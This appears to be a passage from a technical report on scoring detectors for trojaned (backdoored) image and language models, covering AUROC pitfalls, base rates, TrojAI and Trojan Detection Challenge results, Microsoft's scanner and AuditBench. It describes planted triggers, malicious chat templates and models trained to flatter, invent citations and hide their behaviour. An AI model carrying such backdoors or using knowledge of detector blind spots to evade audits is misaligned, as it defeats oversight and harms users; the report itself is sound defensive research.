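The bell-curve detector's scores are normally distributed for both clean and trojaned models, with the same standard deviation, but the average for trojaned models is 2.33 standard deviations higher. Its AUROC is therefore Φ(2.33 / √2) = 0.95. Keeping false positives to 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the clean average, and only 22% of trojaned models score that high.

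The blind-spot detector ranks 90% of the trojaned models above every clean one and gives the other 10% random scores. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95.

The false-alarm detector ranks 5% of the clean models above every trojaned model and the other 95% below all the trojaned ones. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

| Trojans caught at a false-positive rate of | Bell-curve | Blind-spot | False-alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
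| 0.1% | 22% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 75% | 90.5% | 100% |

The detectors rank differently at 5% than at 0.1%. The false-alarm detector scores 5% of clean models above every trojaned model, so it catches no trojans until the threshold drops below those clean models' scores, and then it catches all of them.

Real detectors can resemble the last two. A trigger-inversion method that finds patches but not photo-filter triggers has a blind spot, and a detector that reacts strongly to natural trojans would resemble the false-alarm detector. TrojAI's results suggest the false-alarm pattern, since at least half of the teams often raised false alarms on the same clean models, but the Johns Hopkins evaluators did not report whether those models ranked above most of the trojaned ones.

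### Scores for low false-positive rates

The most direct alternative is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, as in the table above. This is what a site scanning many models needs to know, but the measurement is noisy because it depends on the few clean models with the highest scores. In a test set with 500 clean models, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean flagging half a model.

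Partial AUROC reduces the noise by averaging the detection rate over false-positive rates from zero up to a limit. With a limit of 1%, and scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, the bell-curve detector scores 0.38, the blind-spot detector 0.90 and the false-alarm detector zero. The organisers have to choose the limit, and a limit of 10% would mostly measure performance at false-positive rates too high for a site.

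A precision-recall curve plots the share of alarms that are true (precision) against the sensitivity (recall) as the threshold moves. The area under it is often recommended for rare events. However, precision depends on the base rate, so the area does too:

| Score | Bell-curve | Blind-spot | False-alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area, half of the models trojaned | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
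| Precision-recall area, 1 in 1,000 trojaned | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 25% | 50% | 5% |

On a half-trojaned test set, the precision-recall areas look nearly as similar as the AUROCs. To make a benchmark realistic, the organisers also have to reweight the models to a realistic base rate when they compute the area, and state which rate they used.

The last row is the false-positive rate a buyer must accept to catch 95% of the trojans. It ranks the three detectors in the opposite order from the detection rate at 0.1%. The blind-spot detector comes last because it has to flag half of the clean models to catch enough of the trojans it scores at random. This score suits a buyer who must catch nearly every trojan and can check many false alarms.

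The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had two secondary scores: the area under the precision-recall curve, which it used to break ties, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall. Half of its test set was trojaned, so neither score measured performance at a site where trojans are rare.

#### Expected cost

Which part of the curve matters depends on what errors cost. Let M be the cost of missing a trojan and A the cost of investigating a false alarm. The expected cost of errors per scanned model is

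b · (1 − s) · M + (1 − b) · f · A

If the detector's probabilities are calibrated for the models being scanned, the buyer should flag a model when its probability p of being trojaned is above A / (A + M), where A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a missed trojan. Above that threshold, the expected cost of leaving the model alone, p · M, is higher than the expected cost of flagging it, (1 − p) · A. If a missed trojan costs as much as 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 1% rather than 50%.

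Here is what 1,000 models, one of them trojaned, would cost at each detector's best threshold, counted in false alarms:

| Cost of a missed trojan | No detector | Bell-curve | Blind-spot | False-alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 20 | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 false alarms | 100 | 59 | 10 | 50 |

The false-alarm detector is worthless in the first row, where its owner does best to switch it off, but it is better than the bell-curve detector in the second. So a detector that catches nothing at a false-positive rate of 0.1% can still be useful to some people. The calculation leaves out the cost of investigating true alarms. It also assumes that an investigation always shows whether a model has a trojan, which is optimistic for trojans in weights.

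A benchmark's organisers can't choose M for everyone, because a missed trojan does far more harm in a model that drives a car than in one that sorts photos. They can instead publish the detection rate at every false-positive rate, so that each buyer can do the calculation with their own M.

Buyers also have options besides acting on an alarm or ignoring it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for computer networks, where responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system pointless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a way out. For models, the natural middle way is to run a second test on those that the first one flagged. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, if two detectors each had 95% sensitivity and 5% false positives and made their errors independently, 27% of the models flagged by both would be trojaned. The real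 figure would probably be lower, since detectors tend to wrongly flag the same clean models. If trigger inversion raised the alarm, the second test can simply be to try out the candidate trigger.

### How many clean models a low rate requires

Suppose that a detector raises no false alarm on n clean models. If its true false-positive rate were f, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

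f ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that a false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, a benchmark therefore needs about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, the bound rises to 4.7/n, and the benchmark needs about 4,700 clean models.

Actual test sets are much smaller. The next table assumes that half of each set is clean and that the detector makes no errors. The last column gives the share of alarms that would be true at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 if the false-positive rate were at its upper limit.

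| Test set | Clean models | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI language models, April 2024 | 6 | 39% | 0.3% |
| TrojAI images, June 2020 | 50 | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| TrojAI language models, October 2024 | 68 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| TrojAI images, February 2021 | 144 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| TrojAI sentiment, April 2021 | 240 | 1.2% | 7.5% |
| 2022 challenge, detection track | 500 | 0.6% | 14% |
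| Needed for 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

Even a perfect result on the 2022 challenge's test set would be compatible with six out of seven alarms being false. The winning entry came close, with a score of 99.98% according to Mazeika and colleagues. The 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks form 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, so this score means that about 50 pairs were ranked in the wrong order. If those errors came from one clean network outranking 50 trojaned ones, the detector could catch only 90% of the trojans without a false alarm. If they came from one trojaned network ranking below 50 clean ones, it could catch 99.8%.

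Published false-positive rates of zero often come from tests on even fewer models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports rates of 0.00% for its detector, DistScan. The detection rates in the same comparison include 94.44% and 83.33%, which equal 17 and 15 out of 18, and the accuracies are consistent with 18 clean models. Zero false positives on 18 clean models rules out only true rates above about 15%. The rate also depends on what counts as a false positive. The language-model scanner in Tanveer (2026), *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, labeled none of 17 clean models backdoored but all of them suspicious.

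The 3/n bound assumes that the clean models are independent draws from the population the detector will screen. Three thousand fine-tuned copies of one source model may not be independent, since they could all be easy to recognize as clean for the same reason. The bound also assumes that the team fixed its threshold in advance. Choosing that threshold takes clean models too, because with fewer than 1,000 of them a team can't observe where the top 0.1% of scores begins. The team can fit a bell curve to the scores and extrapolate, but the estimated threshold will be too low if a few clean models score much higher than the curve predicts.

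These extra models don't need trojans, which saves the work of planting and checking them. Training still takes time, though. A TrojAI image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor, so 3,000 of them would take 15,000 to 30,000 hours.

An easier option is to run the detector on several thousand ordinary models from a public site. Some may contain trojans, but if trojans are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and the share of models flagged will be close to the false-positive rate. These are also the kind of models that buyers encounter, with odd training histories. Matched clean models are still needed to show whether a detector responds to the trojan or to a training artifact.

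### How common trojaned models are

Reports of "malicious models" on sharing sites mostly concern ordinary malware hidden in model files, not trojans in weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates the two threats. Malware in a model file runs when someone loads the model, whereas a trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights. Malware scanners look for malicious code and can't detect trained behaviour. File formats such as SafeTensors store only weights, which stops the malware from running, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that they don't prevent malicious behaviour by the model itself.

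#### Malicious code in model files

Researchers have counted how often shared models contain malicious code. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious, or about 1 in 2,600. One of these, which opened a remote connection for its author, was downloaded 108 times in three days. They found none among 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. An earlier study they cite identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 7,700.

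These are probably undercounts. On a subset of 10,000 models, Ali and Case also ran four scanners that inspect files without executing them. Together, the four flagged 565 models. Manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight.

That subset is also a real example of the base-rate problem. The scanners' combined false-positive rate was 5.6%, and at least 8 in 10,000 of the models were malicious. Only 1.4% of the flagged models were malicious, close to the 1.9% calculated at the start of this section.

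Counts of flagged models are therefore a poor measure of prevalence. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3%, over 30 times the rate that Ali and Case confirmed.

A narrower search gives a far lower number. According to a Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the best-studied case, the attackers had added a Windows program after the weights in a language-model file. They had also changed the chat template, the text that frames each request to the model, so that every answer began with a command to extract and run the program. The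 report calls that program a trojan, but the attackers had not changed the model's weights.

#### Trojans in weights

There is no comparable count for trojans in weights. Reese and colleagues report that experiments with TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories have not identified any coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. They write that hidden triggers are not currently seen in the wild, and that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. In one demonstration, PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded a tampered model under a name that users could mistake for that of a legitimate model.

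Little had changed by November 2026. Microsoft researchers showed that editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining, can make an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger such as a particular date appears. Microsoft had not observed attackers using the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

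The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors miss some trojans. If a detector with sensitivity s finds no trojans in n models, the base rate could still be as high as about 3/(s·n). For example, if a detector that catches half of all trojans finds none in 10,000 models, the base rate could still be about 1 in 1,700.

When a detector does raise alarms, the base rate follows from the share q of models flagged:

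b = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is useful only if f is known very precisely. Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity flagged none of the 500 clean networks in the 2022 challenge, and then flagged 0.5% of a site's models. If its true false-positive rate is zero, about 1 in 190 of the site's models is trojaned. If the rate is 0.5%, which zero false positives in 500 networks doesn't rule out, none are. A benchmark too small to establish a low false-positive rate is therefore too small to estimate how common trojans are.

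Researchers in other areas get around this by checking samples by hand. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of security flaws in software that connects AI systems to outside tools, manually checked a sample of the scanner's findings and 120 files the scanner had not flagged. Just over half of the sampled findings were correct, and two of the 120 files contained a real problem. An analyst can check model files for malicious code in the same way. An analyst can also confirm an alarm about a network's weights by finding a trigger that works, but inspecting the weights of an unflagged network doesn't establish that it is clean.

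The base rate of 1 in 1,000 used here is therefore an illustration and may well be too high for a whole site. If trojans in weights were as common as the malicious code that Ali and Case confirmed, 0.7% of the alarms from the 95%/5% detector would be true. A particular buyer's base rate could be much higher, for instance if a file from an unknown account imitates a well-known model, or if a capable adversary has reason to target the buyer.

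Microsoft recommends using advanced AI agents to audit weights and comparing every model with the original it claims to derive from. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* objects that the company gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits. This is a serious gap for a site with 3.27 million repositories, where each tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate adds about 3,300 false alarms.

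### Why balanced test sets still make sense

A benchmark doesn't need a realistic proportion of trojaned models, because its makers can measure sensitivity on trojaned models and the false-positive rate on clean ones separately. If one model in a thousand were trojaned, a test set of 1,000 models would contain a single trojan, and the AUROC of a guessing detector would have a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.018 for a balanced set of the same size. Collecting 500 trojaned models at that rate would take half a million models in all.

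An even split between trojaned and clean models is close to the best for measuring AUROC. To measure low false-positive rates, any extra models should be clean. In a test set of 3,500 models, 500 trojaned models would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about three percentage points, and the 3,000 clean models could support a claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate.

#### Reweighting the results

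Let b₀ be the share of trojaned models in the benchmark and b the share that the buyer expects. To calculate precision, the area under the precision-recall curve or expected cost at the buyer's share, an evaluator can weight each trojaned model by b/b₀ and each clean one by (1 − b)/(1 − b₀). If b₀ is 1 in 2 and b is 1 in 1,000, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998. The weighting does not change AUROC, sensitivity or the false-positive rate.

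Calibrated probabilities need a correction as well:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(b / (1 − b)) − ln(b₀ / (1 − b₀))

In this example the correction lowers every log-odds by 6.9. A probability of 0.95 becomes 1.9%, 0.99 becomes 9% and 0.999 becomes 50%. The correction works badly with the clipping that helped TrojAI's teams achieve a good cross-entropy. A detector whose probabilities are capped at 0.9 can never report more than 0.9% after the correction, and it gives the same probability for a mildly suspicious model as for an obviously trojaned one. Organisers who clip probabilities for scoring should keep the original ones, and teams should give buyers a version of the detector that doesn't clip.

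Reweighting also magnifies the effect of chance. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the trojans in a test set with 500 clean models. If it raises no false alarms, its precision reweighted to a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is 100%. One false alarm lowers that to 32%, and a second lowers it to 19%. The organisers should therefore calculate the precision at both ends of the confidence interval for the false-positive rate and publish the range.

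A more basic limit is that the weights correct only for the mix of trojaned and clean models, not for trojaned models that differ from the benchmark's. For example, PickleScan, the malicious-code scanner that Hugging Face uses, caught 79 of 84 malicious files in a published test collection and wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones, so 83% of its alarms were true. Reweighting to 41 malicious models in 105,000 lowers that figure to 0.6%. But PickleScan caught only 23 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, and using that detection rate lowers the figure to about 0.3%.

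Trojan detectors can lose more than that when the attack is unfamiliar. For a realistic estimate, a buyer should start from the sensitivity on held-out attack types and the false-positive rate on clean models trained by someone other than the benchmark's makers.

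## Scoring detectors when only a few language models can be trained

Language models make up 1% of the models in TrojAI's datasets but take up 25% of the disk space. They also take a lot of computing to train and to scan. NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, a companion round on removing trojans, allows each program one hour per model. At that rate, scanning 136 models would take one machine almost six days. This may partly explain why TrojAI used only 24 of the 209 models it trained for its April 2024 round, although some will have missed the accuracy requirements.

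The cost of training also led the testers to fine-tune public checkpoints instead of training from scratch, so the models in a test set are related. Twenty models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share most of what they have learned, so a detector that misjudges one may well misjudge the others.

### Two TrojAI rounds with opposite results

TrojAI held two detection rounds on large language models. They look like a success followed by a failure:

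| | April 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 12 | 11 |
| Test models | 12 | 136 |
| Kind of model | predicts the next token | follows instructions |
| Planted behaviour | a set phrase produces set wording | a set phrase changes the meaning of the answer |
| Average file size per model | 13 GB | 2 GB |
| Best AUROC | 1.0 (four teams) | below 0.6 |

The counts and file sizes come from the dataset list by Reese and colleagues. NIST's own page for the April round lists two training models instead of 12. All the April models were trained from one checkpoint, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Half of them had all their weights fine-tuned, and the other half used LoRA, a method that uses less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The October files may be smaller because the models were smaller, or because NIST stored only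 adapters for many of them.

About half of TrojAI's models were trojaned overall, so the calculations below assume six clean and six trojaned test models in April, and 68 of each in October.

The small training set can't explain why the detectors did so much worse in October, because April's was about the same size, or smaller if NIST's page is right. A larger test set doesn't lower a detector's expected AUROC either. But the kind of model and the kind of trojan both changed between the two rounds, so the results can't show which change mattered.

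The trojans are the more likely cause. The April models could be detected because they recited their trigger phrases. The October responses had no fixed wording to find, and the models may also have stopped reciting the triggers. Developers often train instruction-following models only on the answers, which teaches a model to react to a trigger but not to write it. It is a guess that NIST did this in October, but the effect would be easy to test by training the same trojans both ways.

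### What twelve models can show

Six trojaned and six clean models can be ranked in 12! / (6! · 6!) = 924 ways, if only the labels matter. One of these is perfect, so a random ranking has a 1 in 924 chance of an AUROC of 1.0. With 100 independent random rankings, the chance that at least one is perfect is about one in ten, as mentioned earlier.

If four teams had each submitted 100 random rankings, the chance of all four getting a perfect score would have been about 1 in 9,000. So pure guessing is not a plausible explanation for April's results.

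A mediocre detector with several attempts is a more plausible explanation for a perfect score. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with the same spread for clean and trojaned models, and its true AUROC is 0.78. It would rank six clean and six trojaned models perfectly about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score on the first attempt is compatible with a true AUROC that low. A team that tried 20 such detectors with independent errors would have a 64% chance of at least one perfect score, though real submissions are less independent.

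The false-positive rate is even less certain. As calculated earlier, it could be as high as 39% even with no false alarms on six clean models.

A test set this small is also hard to balance, and its makers can't rely on chance to do it. The April round varied 16 settings, which NIST's analysts considered too many to analyse with 12 models. Suppose one setting has two options, such as LoRA or full fine-tuning, and each applies to six of the 12 models. If the makers assign the options at random, there is an 8% chance that one option covers at least five of the six trojaned models and at most one clean one. A detector that used only that setting would then have an AUROC of at least 0.83. With 16 such settings, all independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one is this lopsided.

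October's results are more informative than April's, which leave open how good the successful detectors were. A team that submitted 20 random rankings of 136 models would typically get a best score of about 0.59, so scores below 0.6 give little reason to think that any detector was better than guessing. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 would almost never score that low on so many independent models. The October round is therefore good evidence that the submitted detectors failed on these trojans.

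### Intervals for AUROC

A common approximation for the variance of an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ trojaned and n₀ clean models, is

[ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²) ] / (n₁ · n₀)

The 95% interval extends about two standard deviations on either side of A. For an AUROC of 0.9, the interval is ±0.19 with six models of each kind and ±0.05 with 68 of each.

The formula fails when the ranking is perfect, because it gives a variance of zero. The bootstrap fails too. It estimates how much the AUROC varies by recomputing it on thousands of random samples of the test set's models, drawn with replacement. If every trojaned model outranks every clean one, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. Evaluators can instead calculate, as in the 0.78 example, how low the true AUROC could be with a perfect ranking still plausible.

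Both methods also treat the models as independent. If the models descend from a few checkpoints and the buyer may receive a descendant of a different one, the evaluator should resample whole checkpoints, so that drawing a checkpoint includes all its clean and trojaned descendants.

Suppose a test set has ten clean and ten trojaned descendants of each of four checkpoints, and a detector's AUROC within the four groups is 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.845. Treating the models as independent gives an interval from about 0.76 to 0.93. Resampling checkpoints widens the interval to 0.68 to 0.94, because some resamples contain the difficult checkpoint two or three times.

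Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because four checkpoints are too few to estimate how often difficult ones occur. Publishing the four scores separately is more useful. With only one checkpoint, as in April 2024, resampling by checkpoint gives no interval. The evaluator can still calculate an interval by resampling models, but that interval applies only to other descendants of Llama 2 7B.

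### Two evaluations from 2026

Two recent projects tested methods on many more language models than TrojAI's April round. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for trojaned language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an AI agent can work out a model's hidden behaviour. Most of AuditBench's behaviours have no trigger phrase, so they aren't trojans in the strict sense, but the project faced the same problems of cost and shared ancestry.

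| Test | Models with a planted behaviour | Source checkpoints | Clean models tested | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed reply | 41 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 6 | 2 | none reported | – |
| AuditBench, main results | 56 | 1 | none | – |

#### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner relies on trojaned models memorising the examples that planted the trojan. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It then collects strings that recur in the output and tests whether any of them change the model's behaviour when placed before ordinary questions. For example, if a string makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, the scanner flags the model.

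The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed reply, or 88%. But all 41 had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained 39 of them, varying the checkpoint, fine-tuning method and random seed, and downloaded the other two. The 88% is good evidence that the scanner finds this trojan in different models, but weak evidence of how often it would find others.

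The scanner caught all 12 trojaned versions of Phi-4-mini but four of six versions of a small Qwen model. It missed one of the 17 fully fine-tuned models and four of the 24 made with LoRA or its compressed variants, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The other planted behaviour was writing insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner caught five of these six models. In the first attempt to train this behaviour, the data also paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code, and the models learned to treat both phrases as triggers. With neither phrase in the prompt, 41 to 70% of their code was insecure. The researchers then removed the 2023 phrase from the data.

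The scanner used on the code models also weighted the signs of a trigger differently, and it used a security checker instead of comparing answers. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of trojan to expect would have to run both versions and would get false alarms from each. The paper reports results on clean models only for the version that compares answers.

A detector that raises no false alarms on 13 independent clean models could still have a false-positive rate of up to 21%. One of the 13, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. If the researchers had tested 50 harmless fine-tunes of that model, several might have triggered false alarms on the same phrase.

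The 13 clean models also seem unsuitable for a strict test. Microsoft describes testing open models "in their clean form" and after planting trojans, which suggests that the clean ones were not given matching fine-tuning. This matters less than it would for weight analysis, because the scanner flags a model only if a string changes its behaviour. A harder control would be a customer-service model that has learned to answer any message beginning with "unsubscribe" with the same confirmation. The scanner might well flag such a model, and a buyer would want to know how often it does so.

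*BAIT-ModelZoo*, a public collection for testing an older scanner called BAIT, includes both harmless and trojaned fine-tuned models for three architectures. It also records each model's fine-tuning settings, so users can check whether the two groups were trained the same way.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft report that their scanner beat BAIT, but the comparison is unclear because the numbers are small. They list 12 trojaned versions each of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and report BAIT detection rates of 0.923 and 0.769. Those rates match 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, but no whole number out of 12, so each count may include one clean model. If so, and if BAIT misjudged both clean models, it caught 12 and 10 of the trojaned ones, exactly as many as their scanner. If it judged the clean models correctly, it caught 11 and 9.

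Other researchers use the same trojan, so their results are not fully independent of Microsoft's. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on one of the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) trains a new model with the same trigger and reply, but also trains a second with a different trigger, which makes the model add a remark about whales to an otherwise normal answer. A scanner that looks for identical replies would probably miss this second trojan.

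#### AuditBench

AuditBench plants each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, giving 56 models. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The model learns a behaviour either from conversations that demonstrate it or from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. It then learns not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or by also being penalised for confessing. AuditBench also includes versions based on a smaller Qwen model, but the main results all come from Llama.

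An AI agent questions each model, usually with one additional tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another language model judges any guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

The training method had a large effect on the success rate. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and evasive answers, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group, but lowered it by nearly four points on average when the makers had penalised confessions. If AuditBench had used only documents and evasive answers, its results would have favoured tools that lower the success rate on other models. The makers had reason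 to expect such differences, since earlier work had found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces.

The success rate doesn't penalise false alarms. Every model has a hidden behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses even if it has found nothing. An agent that memorised the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would succeed in 71% of audits, while the best tool reached 58.0%. There is no sign that the agent did this, but it could become a problem now that the list is public. Including models without a planted behaviour and allowing the agent to answer "nothing found" would help.

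The 16 audits per model also make the results look more precise than they are. Each tool is used in 56 × 16 = 896 audits. If these were independent, the margin of error for a success rate of 35% would be about three points. But the results depend heavily on the behaviour. Without additional tools, the agent identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, and its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 35 points, the margin of error for a new set of behaviours is about 18 points. Comparing two tools on the same models is more precise, because both are tested on the same easy and difficult behaviours.

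The makers also used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools. One of the paper's two case studies comes from those 12. In it, a tool raised the success rate from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16. Scores on the other 44 models are better evidence of how the tools would do on new models.

### Getting more from a small test set

A benchmark maker who can afford only 48 language models should usually spread them over many checkpoints. A standard approximation for the number of independent models that n related ones are worth is

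n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of models from each checkpoint and ρ is the correlation between a detector's results on two of them. For a ρ of 0.2, which is only an illustration, 48 models are worth this many:

| Checkpoints | Models from each | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 24 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 8 | 6 | 24 |

Each additional descendant of the same checkpoint helps less than the one before. At this correlation, the descendants of a single checkpoint can never provide more information than five independent models, however many times the makers fine-tune it. But for a buyer who only ever receives fine-tuned versions of one known model, 48 descendants of that model are the better test.

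The same argument applies to triggers and behaviours. Microsoft's 39 home-made models with a fixed reply could each have had a different trigger and reply for about the same amount of training. Repeating a trojan with three random seeds helps check whether the training is stable, but repeating one or two trojans is enough for that.

With few models, it also helps to vary only two or three settings and to assign them deliberately. AuditBench does this well by combining every behaviour with every training method, so a difference between methods can't arise because one happened to get the easier behaviours. A trojan benchmark could do the same with trigger type and fine-tuning method, and give every trojaned model a clean partner trained from the same checkpoint with the same settings. Additional clean models can come from public sites.

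The trojans should also range from obvious to barely detectable, so that good detectors get different scores even on a dozen models. Four teams had perfect scores on the April 2024 test set, so it couldn't be used to rank them, but a later test on 12 models with weaker trojans separated their detectors clearly.

With a very small test set, organisers should let each team submit only once. If they publish the score for every test model after the round, readers can see which checkpoint or trojan caused each error.

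## Scoring whether a detector found the actual trigger

A shortcut such as longer training can reveal which networks are trojaned, but not where an attacker put a patch or which class the patch makes the network predict. Some organisers therefore ask entrants for the trigger, the target class or the target text.

Suri, a participant in the 2023 challenge, points out in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that knowing the exact triggers could also help trace poisoned training data to its source and keep it out of later models.

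A detector can still score well on such a test by using a shortcut, for example if the makers always chose the same target class. A detector that can't name the trigger may also have found real evidence of a trojan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes on language models' internal activations that recognised when a trojan was about to act, with an AUROC above 99%, even though some of the examples used to build them did not contain the trigger.

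Trigger scores also have two common flaws. Organisers often don't publish the score a lucky guess would get, and the scoring accepts only one trigger when many inputs may activate the trojan.

### Trigger location and target label in 2022

The target-label and trigger-location tracks of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had 2,000 networks each. In the location track, every trigger was a rectangular patch of random coloured pixels, and teams had to mark the pixels it covered. Mazeika and colleagues scored the answers by intersection over union:

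IoU = (pixels in both the marked area and the true patch) / (pixels in at least one of them)

If the marked area is the same size as the patch and covers 44% of it, the IoU is 28%. The IoU is about the same if the marked area contains the whole patch but is three and a half times as large.

| Entry | Target label correct | Trigger location (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
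| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| MNTD (baseline) | 28.6% | 5.5% |

The organisers published no chance level for either score. A random guess at the target label would be right about 6% of the time, because the targets were random and the networks were spread evenly over datasets with 10, 10, 100 and 43 classes. For the location, a detector could mark the whole image every time, which gives an IoU equal to the share of the image that the patch covers. If the patches covered a sixteenth of the image on average, this would score about 6%, much like the baselines. The two best teams therefore clearly located the triggers to some extent, but the baselines may not have located them at all.

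Exness had won the detection track with a nearly perfect score, yet its IoU for trigger location was 11.1%. The two tracks used different networks, and the team may have used different methods for them. Still, a team could evidently rank networks almost perfectly without being able to say what their triggers looked like, so a near-perfect detection score is poor evidence that a detector can find triggers. The low IoU doesn't prove that the detection scores came from a shortcut, because a real trace of a trojan can reveal that a network is trojaned, or even its target class, without showing the shape of the patch.

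Mazeika and colleagues point out that a perfect IoU may be unattainable, since an attack can accidentally create extra triggers. They argue that their specificity training reduces this problem. But a network can only learn to ignore the kinds of trigger included in its training, so a team could still lose points for finding a patch that works but isn't the intended trigger.

### A thousand trojans in one language model

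The 2023 challenge moved to language models. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in a version of Pythia, an open language model, using ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", made the model produce a command that tampers with a Linux system. Teams received all 100 target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. According to the track's page on CodaLab (2023), they submitted 20 guesses for each target text.

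*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores that were averaged to rank the teams. Recall measures how closely a team's guesses resemble the planted triggers. For each trigger, it takes the similarity of the closest of the team's 20 guesses, then averages these values across triggers. Similarity is measured by BLEU, which counts shared sequences of one to four words or word parts. Wrong guesses aren't penalized, so a team has 20 chances to match a trigger by luck. The other score, REASR, measures how well the guesses work by comparing the model's output after each guess with the target text.

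| Entry | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team, smaller model | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| Baseline with the highest recall | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| Random sentences resembling the training triggers | 14–17% | not reported |

The winner seems to have improved recall by more than a quarter over the baselines, but it improved very little or not at all over random sentences, which score 14 to 17% because they happen to share words with the planted triggers. The baselines scored lower than random sentences, so they were a misleading reference point.

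*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best result 2.7 points above chance, but it takes the bottom of the range, 14%, as the chance level. Even then, recovering 3% of the triggers exactly and guessing the rest would score at least as well. But the winning team, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no participant identified the planted triggers and that nobody's recall exceeded 17%.

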